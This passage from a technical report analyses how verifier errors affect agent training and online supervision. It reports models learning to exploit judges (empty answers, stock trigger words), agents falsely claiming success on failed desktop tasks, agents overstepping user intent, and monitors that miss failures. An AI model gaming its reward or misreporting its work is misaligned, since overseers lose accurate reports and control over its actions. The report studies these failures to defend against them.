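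The very strict verifier looks better at the start, with a J of 0.60 against 0.37 for the lenient one. But after two rounds, most of its agent's remaining failures are ones the verifier always accepts, so its false positive rate has risen from 10% to 76% and its J has fallen to −0.06. The agent's success rate rises only while J is above zero, so it peaks at this point.

False negatives are therefore more dangerous here than in a single round of cloning. The very strict verifier rejects 30% of successes, which gives the failures it always accepts a large advantage. If it accepted every success, those failures could never overtake the successes, and the agent's success rate would level off at about 98%.

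Few developers would run 37 rounds. An agent that usually takes its most probable action may also drop a shortcut it used only 1% of the time, but the same tendency would entrench the shortcut on tasks where it is already the agent's usual behaviour.

### Using the verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, rejected attempts also affect the agent. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works like this:

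1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The method converts each reward into an advantage, (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. A false positive therefore reinforces a failed attempt as strongly as a true positive reinforces a successful one, and a false negative discourages an attempt that worked. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

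Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what errors do to this process. They treat a model's possible answers to a question as either good or bad, and follow the probability of a good answer as training proceeds. In this report's notation, the success rate on one task changes at the rate

ds/dt = η × J × s² × (1 − s)² / √(p(1 − p)),

where η sets the size of each training step and p is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

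- If J is above 0, the success rate rises towards 100%.
- If J is 0, there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- If J is below 0, the success rate falls towards zero.

When J is above 0, the verifier's errors slow the agent's learning but don't change the success rate it eventually reaches. At a success rate of 47%, the formula implies that an agent trained with the lenient verifier learns at 40% of the speed it would with an error-free verifier, and an agent trained with the stricter one at 55%. False negatives also slow the final stage. With either verifier, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% takes about eight times as long as raising it from 47% to 99%, compared with only about twice as long without false negatives.

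Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on Python problems and injecting errors into its rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. At the same J, false positives lowered the score more than false negatives did. According to Gupta and Joshi, when J was 0.3 the model scored 14.6 if most errors were false positives and 16.0 if most were false negatives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Both kinds of error therefore lowered the final score within a limited training budget.

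The theory makes several assumptions:

- The chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. No kind of wrong answer is easier to get past the verifier than another.
- The model sometimes succeeds before training, because reinforcement learning needs at least some good answers to strengthen.
- Nothing holds the model close to its starting point. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from it, and Gupta and Joshi note that training then settles at a level that depends on J, so more training may not make up for the errors.

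The theory still holds if J changes during training, but the sign of J then gives only the current direction. In the example with the always-accepted failure, J was 0.60 before the first round and negative after the second, so the first measurement was of little use for predicting the result.

An improvement in the agent doesn't prove that J was positive either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems.

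### Random errors and errors the agent can exploit

Several experiments have tested how many wrong verdicts training can tolerate, and their conclusions seem to conflict. They all used mathematics, code or science questions, where researchers know the right answer and can add errors on purpose, and none trained an agent that acts in a browser or on a desktop.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using 374 problems with three tests each. They randomly chose groups of attempts at the same problem and reversed every pass and fail in those groups. On 90 other problems, the model's score late in training stayed within 1 point of the score without reversals (89.0) when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 2 points at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%. The results are less certain than the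 title suggests, since the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 20% of groups, 80% of the updates point the right way and 20% the wrong way, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average, and none would be left if it happened to 50%.

Errors did more harm when they affected attempts separately than when they affected whole groups at the same rate. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the model's best score was 86.4. It was 89.1 when they reversed 10% of groups and 90.0 when they reversed none.

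They also replaced the tests with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. This part of their study is closest to an agent's verifier. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier gave a best score of 87.1, and training with a 4-billion-parameter one gave 70.4. The untrained model scored 48.7, so even the weaker verifier helped, but the model trained with it missed almost half of the possible gain. Each result comes from a single training run.

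Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors in that study were wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies resolves most of the conflict by separating random errors from systematic ones. Random errors partly cancel out over many attempts because they have no consistent direction. A systematic error, such as a reference answer that matches the model's own mistake, rewards the same mistake every time. The most harmful errors are those the model can learn to trigger, since it can then earn the reward without solving the problem.

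#### What happens when a model finds a trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares these kinds of error under controlled conditions. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. The verifier had access to the right answers, and the researchers introduced one specific fault at a time. Each model trained for 500 steps, making four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 test problems.

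| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a harmless stock word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
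| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random faults mostly delayed learning. Rejecting one format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

When the verifier accepted near misses, both models improved at first and then stopped improving. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every answer they gave, so all attempts at a problem received the same reward and the models had nothing to learn from.

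The two word-based faults led to different results because the models used the words in different ways. They added the harmless word to working that was mostly correct, but used the other word when presenting calculations with made-up results. Training strengthened this habit along with the word, and accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues measure this link with what they call the conditional advantage:

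C = the average true advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger.

The true advantage comes from correct verdicts, so C is positive if attempts with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The researchers trained OLMo with about 60 different trigger phrases. Common triggers with a negative C led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear during training and did little harm. Triggers with a positive C led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

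This suggests that agent developers should first look for verifier errors that reward common habits. For example, agents often take the first search result, which usually fails when the user wants the cheapest item. A verifier that always accepts this habit on such tasks could make the agent much worse. An error that is just as consistent but depends on a rare sequence of clicks is less urgent. However, the always-accepted failure shows that a rare habit can also spread if the verifier rejects many real successes. Egashira and colleagues did not test a rare habit with such a verifier in the trigger experiments, because their verifier accepted every right answer.

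The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the models. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both. But the models trained on its verdicts ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The damage also depended on how consistently the harmful trigger worked. When it worked 80% of the time instead of always, the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting it and trained almost normally. A verifier that varies its checks might therefore be harder to exploit, but no one seems to have tested this on agents.

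#### Triggers in real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues planted the faults they studied, but models also find faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs against a model judge on mathematics problems collapsed. Within about 170 steps, the models in those runs mostly settled on submitting empty answers, which the judge accepted. In another study, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the same stock opening.

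A systematic error in the verifier does less damage if the model can't trigger it. In one experiment with incomplete program tests, for instance, training rewards rose but accuracy on other problems stayed the same. The model's existing behaviour also matters, because training can reinforce outputs that trigger the error only if the model produces them at least occasionally.

A judge's accuracy before training only roughly indicates whether training on its verdicts will help. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds may not carry over to agent verifiers, because accuracy also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

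### Verifiers get worse as the agent improves

Even if an agent never finds a trigger, training can lower the verifier's TNR by making the agent's mistakes harder to detect. The drop in TNR mentioned earlier comes from *Variation in Verification*, in which Qwen2.5-72B had a TNR of 0.68 when judging mathematics answers from the fairly weak Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 when judging those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

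At a TNR of 0.17, J can't be higher than 0.17. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, a round of cloning would multiply the odds of success by only 1.2, compared with 3.1 at a TNR of 0.68. Training would still improve the agent, but very slowly, and a small number of false negatives could push J below zero.

These figures come from two different models, so they don't show how far the TNR falls while one model trains. The same limitation applies to the web agents that Andrade and colleagues compared, since the stronger agent wasn't a further-trained version of a weaker one.

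Gupta and Joshi describe two cases in which researchers tracked errors during training, though neither involved agents. In one, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In the other, the model was rewarded for answers that agreed with the majority of its own answers. The accuracy of this reward fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward rose.

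Harder tasks also make verifiers reject more right answers. In *Variation in Verification*, verifiers rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a right answer when their own solution is wrong. In the hard set, the verifier's reasoning contained such a mistake for 39.1% of the wrongly rejected answers.

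Developers often give an agent harder tasks as it improves, which can combine both problems. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts at hard tasks succeed, and another 1% fail in a way that the verifier always accepts. If the verifier rejects 49% of successes, those failures outnumber the successes after four rounds of cloning.

### Agents trained on a model's verdicts

Several projects have trained agents this way, and the agents improved a great deal. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small vision-language model to operate Android phones, with a larger model judging each attempt. The small model's success rate rose from 17.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.8% for filtered behaviour cloning. The test scores also came from a model-based evaluator, so they may contain some of its errors.

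*WebRL* (2024), by Qi, Liu and colleagues, provides stronger evidence because it tested the agents with the benchmark's own checks. The researchers trained a separate model to judge attempts and generated new tasks from the ones the agent had failed. The success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. The method also limits how much the agent can change in each phase, which should slow the spread of both bad and good habits.

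Two other systems rely less on tasks written by people. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator* (PAE; Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has one model propose web tasks and another judge the agent's attempts, and uses the verdicts as rewards. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly trains the agent on its own attempts, together with a second model that predicts what a web page will show after an action. It reports a gain of about 10% over earlier self-training agents. The predicted pages add another source of error, because an attempt that succeeds on a predicted page can fail on the real one.

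These results are consistent with a J above zero for most of the training. They don't show how close the agents came to the point where further training would have harmed them. To find out, a researcher would have to measure TPR and TNR on each new version of the agent. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

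### Correcting for the errors

Developers can try to correct the training signal, recheck some of the verdicts, or improve the verifier. Researchers have tested most of these methods on only one kind of error.

#### Adjusting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to adjust the training signal. The first replaces each reward r with

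(r − FPR) / J.

This applies the Rogan–Gladen correction for benchmark scores to one attempt at a time, and it is just as unstable when J is small. With the lenient verifier, an accepted attempt counts as +1.27 and a rejected one as −1.43. These values average 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures.

The second method needs only the false negative rate. It gives accepted attempts a weight of FNR and rejected attempts a weight of FNR − 1, or +0.10 and −0.90 with the lenient verifier. These weights average zero for successes and −J for failures, so the agent learns by moving away from failures.

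Both adjustments have to come after GRPO has compared the attempts at a task, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel them out. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Such a change can recover progress lost to random errors, but the agent can't learn from it which accepted attempts were failures.

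Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics tests from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. Such errors are harder to handle than purely random noise, but the model had no trigger it could use to reliably get wrong answers accepted.

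El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) also estimate the error rates and correct the training update in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They first tested the method on mathematics and code with simulated errors at known rates. They then used real reward models and estimated their error rates from labelled examples. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of up to 6.7 points on mathematics with these models.

Neither group tested its corrections against errors that the model can learn to trigger. Cai and colleagues' second method also failed on wrong references that followed the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

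#### Appeals against rejections

Cai and colleagues' main verifier is a set of rules for comparing mathematical answers. To estimate its false negative rate during training, they send a random sample of the answers it rejects to a second verifier, a small language model. If the second verifier accepts some of them, the estimate goes up.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B |
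|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| Rules alone | 31.6 | 15.9 |
| Language-model judge alone | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| Rules, with appeals that change the reward | 30.1 | 14.1 |
| Rules, with appeals used to correct the training update | 33.7 | 17.3 |

Using appeals to correct the update raised scores by 1 or 2 points over the rules alone. Using them to overturn individual rejections lowered both scores, possibly because the second verifier also accepted wrong answers. The judge alone did worse than the rules and left Llama worse than before training.

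Appeals of this kind suit rules that reject good answers but rarely accept bad ones, and they would also suit a strict agent verifier such as the Universal Verifier. A lenient verifier needs checks on the attempts it accepts. A developer could send a random sample of these to a person, or to a verifier that can inspect the machine, and look for recurring failures.

#### Retraining the verifier and adding trusted checks

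When a model has learned to exploit its judge, the developer can retrain the judge on examples of the trick. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this lowered the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems. However, a new search found other tricks that made the retrained judges accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers. The test also covered only one combination of model and judge.

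Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough for models that would have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

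This would take far too many labels for human reviewers. With 256 attempts per step and 500 steps, one trusted step in ten requires 12,800 reliable verdicts, and one in two requires 64,000. Agent developers could get that many only from task-specific scripts, so it makes sense to include some tasks with good scripts in the training set. These tasks need to cover the situations in which the verifier makes mistakes, since an agent could learn to compare prices on a scripted shopping site and still take shortcuts elsewhere.

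Human labels are more useful for deciding when to stop. After each round of cloning, or at intervals during reinforcement learning, people can label a random sample of the new agent's attempts. If the success rate in these labels levels off or falls while the verifier's acceptance rate rises, that is a warning sign. In the example with the very strict verifier, 300 labels per round would probably reveal the drop from 94% after round two to 89% after round five. The developer could then return to the best earlier version of the agent and search the failures the verifier accepted for the habit that was spreading.

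## Supervising an agent while it works

In online supervision, a verifier that detects the missing price comparison in the deodorant attempt can send the agent back to sort the category by price. The agent continues from the cart page instead of starting over, as it would if it retried after the attempt had ended.

### When to check and how to intervene

The developer can run the check at three points:

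- **When the agent declares that it is done.** The verifier sees the whole attempt and usually needs only one check. But the check comes too late if the agent has already bought the wrong item, and it never happens if the agent runs out of steps.
- **Every few steps.** The verifier can catch an agent that is drifting away from the task, but it has to judge unfinished work. A missing price comparison may simply come later.
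- **Before an action.** The verifier can prevent a mistake that would be hard to undo, but it has to predict what the action will do.

A check at the end of a run covers most failures because agents rarely report that they have failed. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, and it failed 71 of them. The agent claimed success in 64 of the failed runs and never declared a failure. Six of the other seven used up their 100 steps.

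If the verifier rejects the work, the system can give the agent written feedback, undo its last action or make it plan again. It can also stop the run or hand it to a person or a stronger model. Alternatively, the agent can propose several actions and the verifier can choose one.

The right moment to intervene depends on the cost of each error. If q is the chance that an action is harmful, H the harm it would do and C the cost of a false alarm, blocking the action is worthwhile when

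q > C / (C + H).

If an unwanted purchase is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary retry, the system should block the purchase whenever q, the probability that it is unwanted, is above about 2%. Blocking a click that the agent can easily reverse should require much stronger evidence that the click is wrong.

### Rescued and broken runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measure supervision by comparing the same tasks with and without it. If R is the share of failing runs that supervision rescues and D the share of successful runs that it breaks, then

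change in success rate = (1 − s) × R − s × D.

Supervision therefore helps only if the agent's failure rate, 1 − s, is above D / (R + D).

Both R and D depend on the agent as well as the verifier. To rescue a run, the verifier must detect the failure and give useful feedback, and the agent must be able to act on that feedback. If the verifier misses a failure, the run stays as it was, and a false alarm breaks a run only if the agent responds by abandoning correct work.

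### Supervision on web and desktop tasks

Andrade and colleagues tested supervision with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. On VisualWebArena, the agent used the same model and had up to 30 steps, and the verifier checked its work whenever it reported that it was finished. On OSWorld, the agent was UI-TARS-1.5 and had up to 50 steps, and the verifier checked its work every five steps. Each success rate is an average over three runs.

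| | VisualWebArena | Tokens used (VisualWebArena) | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 1× | 22% |
| With the ordinary verifier | 46% | 1.5× | 24% |
| With self-grounded verification | 54% | 2.2× | 27% |

The ordinary verifier, which has a strong agreement bias, barely helped on VisualWebArena. Self-grounded verification added 9 points. (One of the paper's appendices gives gains of only 5 and 2 points on the two benchmarks, perhaps from an earlier version of the experiment.)

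False alarms did little damage. The self-grounded verifier wrongly rejected a successful run on 7.4% of the web tasks, but the agent still succeeded on about nine in ten of these (6.6% of all the web tasks, with failures on 0.8%). Pan and colleagues' agent, which had to start again after a rejection, nearly always failed when a successful run was rejected. A supervised agent keeps its work, and in this experiment the prompt showed the agent its previous response beside the feedback, and the agent could decide whether to revise.

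The paper gives conflicting figures for the other outcomes. Feedback turned failures into successes on 10% of all tasks according to the main text, but on 14% of the tasks that initially failed, or about 8% of all tasks, according to an appendix. The 10% figure fits the results better, because a net gain of 9 points with 0.8 points of broken runs requires rescues on about 9.8% of tasks. That makes R about 18% and D about 2%. At those rates, supervision helps any agent that fails on more than about 9% of its tasks.

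After most correct warnings, the agent still failed the task. With a TNR of 0.71, the self-grounded verifier would have correctly rejected failed runs on about 39% of tasks, and the agent went on to complete only a quarter of those. The ordinary verifier, with a TNR of 0.47, would have correctly rejected failed runs on about 26% of tasks. If the agent had completed a quarter of those too, its success rate would have risen by about 6 points instead of the actual 1. The ordinary verifier probably flagged runs that were harder to fix, gave less useful feedback, or both.

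Individual runs show how the same kind of feedback can lead to different results:

- In one shopping task, the agent found a product that closely matched the request but wasn't the cheapest. After the verifier pointed this out, the agent went back, sorted the results and chose the right item.
- In another, the verifier correctly told the agent to calculate shipping costs before leaving a review. The agent made a series of poor moves and never recovered.
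- In a third, the agent had the right answer from the start. The verifier made it search for the product and then open the product page, and the agent gave the same answer each time.
- The mistaken demand for the cheapest item across both Ohio and Pennsylvania ruined a correct run, because the agent couldn't find its way back to the Ohio listings and ran out of steps.

#### Checking at the end or every five steps

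Andrade and colleagues also varied the timing of the checks:

| | OSWorld | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary verifier, at the end | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary verifier, every five steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Self-grounded, at the end | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Self-grounded, every five steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

Agents scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher with more frequent checks in all four comparisons. If the three runs of each task are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error for each difference is about 2.6 points on VisualWebArena and 3.6 on OSWorld, so none of the four differences is statistically significant on its own.

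Checking more often may help on the desktop because UI-TARS could quickly reach a state that was hard to recover from, for instance by deleting a file. But the effect varied between applications. With self-grounded verification, checking every five steps instead of only at the end raised success from 36% to 47% on the email tasks but lowered it from 35% to 29% on the presentation tasks. Each application has few tasks, so these differences may be due to chance.

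The gains from supervision were smaller with a weaker model. When Gemini 2.0 Flash acted as both agent and verifier on VisualWebArena, the agent succeeded on 36% of tasks, whether it worked alone or with ordinary supervision. Self-grounded verification added about 3 percentage points.

### False alarms add up

Each extra check is another chance to interrupt a run that is going well. If each check has a false-alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is

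1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| False-alarm rate per check | 10 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 16% | 83% | 99% |

The last row uses the stricter verifier's false negative rate, which was measured on finished attempts. The rate on unfinished attempts could be quite different.

A verifier's errors on the same run are seldom independent. If it misunderstands one task, it may object at every check on that task but never object on others. In the extreme case, a verifier with a 5% false-alarm rate per check would interrupt only 5% of sound runs, however many checks there were, but it would interrupt those runs at every check. If errors were independent, ten checks would interrupt about 40% of sound runs. Real verifiers probably fall somewhere between the two.

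To keep the chance of any false alarm in ten independent checks at 5%, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate per check to about 0.5%, which would also make the verifier miss more failures. The developer could instead combine the evidence from all the checks so far. *E-valuator* (2025) does this by turning a verifier's step-by-step scores into a single running statistic. It raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold set to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

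A betting game shows how such a guarantee can work. A monitor starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the run will fail, at odds that are fair if the run is sound. On a sound run it can't expect to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance that its money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises the alarm only when its money has grown twentyfold, it will interrupt at most 5% of sound runs, even if it checks after every step.

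Kumar and colleagues evaluate a monitor of this kind, but their main results come from a simpler method. Their monitor isn't a model-based verifier. At each step it calculates a risk score S from signs of trouble, such as heavy token use, unusual screen changes and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. It adds up the risk as

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

Ordinary steps bring the total W back towards zero, while repeated signs of trouble raise it until it reaches the alarm threshold. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, so they needed no examples of failures.

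With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor interrupted 6.6% of successful runs. It caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. A monitor that only counted tokens caught 34% under the same limit. Both monitors tend to miss short failures in which nothing looks unusual, and model-based verifiers tend to accept those same failures.

When the monitor raised an alarm, the system switched the planning to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. The number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361. According to the paper's abstract, the alarms rescued 23 failures, but the task counts imply a net gain of 15. A gain of 23 matches a different test, in which the researchers sent the stronger model to runs they already knew had failed and the number of solved tasks rose to 313.

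### When accurate warnings make an agent worse

A critic can predict failures well and still lower the agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts. It had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it gave a step from a failing run a higher risk score than one from a successful run 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or kept it and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of 15 actions.

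The table shows the results on 100 questions from HotPotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several sources, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | No critic | Undo the last action | Add a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |

With the same method, MiniMax lost at least 26 points and GLM lost at most 3. All the harmful interventions on HotPotQA came at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After one rollback, the agent often dropped a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions.

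Timing warnings with the critic worked little better than giving them at random. Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic's timing and 49% with about as many warnings at random steps. More detailed feedback didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation in place of the generic warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

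Even with a perfect critic, which would have the system undo actions only in runs that would otherwise fail, the estimated gain was only 4 to 8 points. Always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have gained 7 to 11 points.

Supervision did help where failure was common. In a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen failed 89% of the time, with an R of about 12% and a D of about 56%. This failure rate was above the threshold D / (R + D), which was about 82%, so the formula predicted a gain. In the full test on 202 tasks, adding a warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

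Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot on 50 to 100 tasks before switching supervision on. This is sound advice, but a pilot of this size measures D poorly when the agent rarely succeeds. The published rates are consistent with 16 successes in 150 attempts, with the intervention breaking nine of the 16. The 95% interval for D therefore runs from 33% to 77%. Even if R were known exactly, the threshold could be anywhere from about 73% to 87%.

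These results show that a good AUROC isn't enough to justify intervening, but they don't show that supervision usually harms strong agents, because the critic was small and the interventions were deliberately simple. On VisualWebArena, the verifier gave specific feedback and waited until the agent had finished, which avoided the early interruptions that caused the harm on HotPotQA. D was only about 2% there.

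### A robot experiment with 50 runs

Andrade and colleagues also supervised a simulated robot arm that had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a tool on it. Every 20 time steps, the verifier compared the first image with the latest one and could make the robot's policy replan its movements. Each run lasted up to 700 time steps, enough for about 35 checks.

| | At least one part done | Both parts done | Replans |
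|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 68% | 24% | 88 |
| With the ordinary verifier | 78% | 16% | 89 |
| With self-grounded verification | 72% | 32% | 96 |

The paper's explanation is that the ordinary verifier helped the robot with the first part but approved too much to guide it through the second. The sample is too small to establish this. The robot alone completed the task in 12 of 50 runs (95% interval for the success rate about 14% to 37%), compared with 8 of 50 with the ordinary verifier (about 8% to 29%) and 16 of 50 with the self-grounded one (about 21% to 46%).

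The gain from self-grounded verification is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points if the runs are independent. An 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gain would require about 490 runs per condition. The harm from the ordinary verifier is just as uncertain. It is also hard to explain, because the number of replans hardly changed (89 compared with 88), although the verifier may have changed when they happened.

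### Checking and ranking actions before they run

Some critics judge each action before the agent carries it out. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, built one called HIVIG, which works as follows:

1. The critic updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved so far.
2. The agent reads the summary and proposes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates.
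3. The system marks those coordinates on the screenshot, so that the critic judges where the click will land and not just what the agent says it is clicking.
4. The critic predicts what the action will do and rates it good or bad.
5. If the rating is bad, the critic explains the error and the agent revises the action.

The researchers trained the critic on 52,000 examples. A model made many of them by altering a correct action to include a common mistake. The next table gives success rates for an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash.

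| | Web | Phone | Desktop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| Choosing the better-scored of two actions | 29.9% | 57.2% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| GUI-Critic-R1, an older critic | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| HIVIG | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% |

HIVIG raised the average by 9 points, although part of the gain comes from the progress summary. GUI-Critic-R1, an older critic trained for phone interfaces, lowered the average by about 5 points. But it slightly raised the average of a weaker agent, Qwen3-VL-32B, from 31.0% to 32.4%. As with the formula for R and D, a critic that helps an agent that fails often can harm one that has more successes to lose.

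Scoring two proposed actions and taking the higher-scoring one made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues point out that a score helps little when all the proposals are poor, while a written explanation can suggest an action the agent hadn't considered.

#### Verifiers that guide a search

An agent can also explore several paths before it commits to one. It tries different actions, a verifier scores the states they lead to, and the search continues from the most promising state. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), the verifier is a multimodal model that reads the task, the screenshots, the earlier actions and the address of the current page. *ExACT* (2024) compares scoring by a single model with scoring by a debate between several models.

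These scores estimate how likely the agent is to succeed from a given state. If a score is too high, the search wastes steps on a path that fails, and if it is too low, the search drops a good path. The agent must also be able to return to earlier states, so it can't try out a real purchase during the search.

The simplest case to calculate is a choice between two finished attempts. Suppose a yes-or-no verifier judges two independent attempts at the same task, and the system picks one at random if the verdicts agree. The gain over a single attempt is

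J × s × (1 − s).

For an agent with a 47% success rate, this adds 9 percentage points with the lenient verifier, 14 with the stricter one and 25 with a perfect one. More attempts bring the success rate closer to the verifier's precision (60% for the lenient verifier, 72% for the stricter one) but never above it.

Search also uses many tokens. According to Andrade and colleagues, the tree-search agent scored 29% on VisualWebArena with 4.9 times as many tokens as their unsupervised agent, and *ExACT*'s method scored 34% with 9.3 times as many. Their own agent with self-grounded supervision scored 54% with 2.2 times as many. The unsupervised agent already scored 45%, more than either search agent, so this isn't a fair test of search against feedback.

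### Supervision of deployed agents

Developers who supervise deployed agents often check whether an action is allowed rather than whether the task will succeed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. It blocks actions that could do serious damage and the user hasn't authorised, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up.

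The system reduces false alarms in two ways. Actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file, skip the review. For the rest, a fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons more carefully about the flagged actions only. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. (Anthropic calls these false positives, because its classifier looks for danger, not success.)

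Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 such actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Anthropic limits the disruption from each one by giving the agent the reason for the block, so the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

The second stage also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The full system missed nine of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, or 17%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

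In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this mode with human approval, which is also prone to error, since users approve 97% of the requests they see. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

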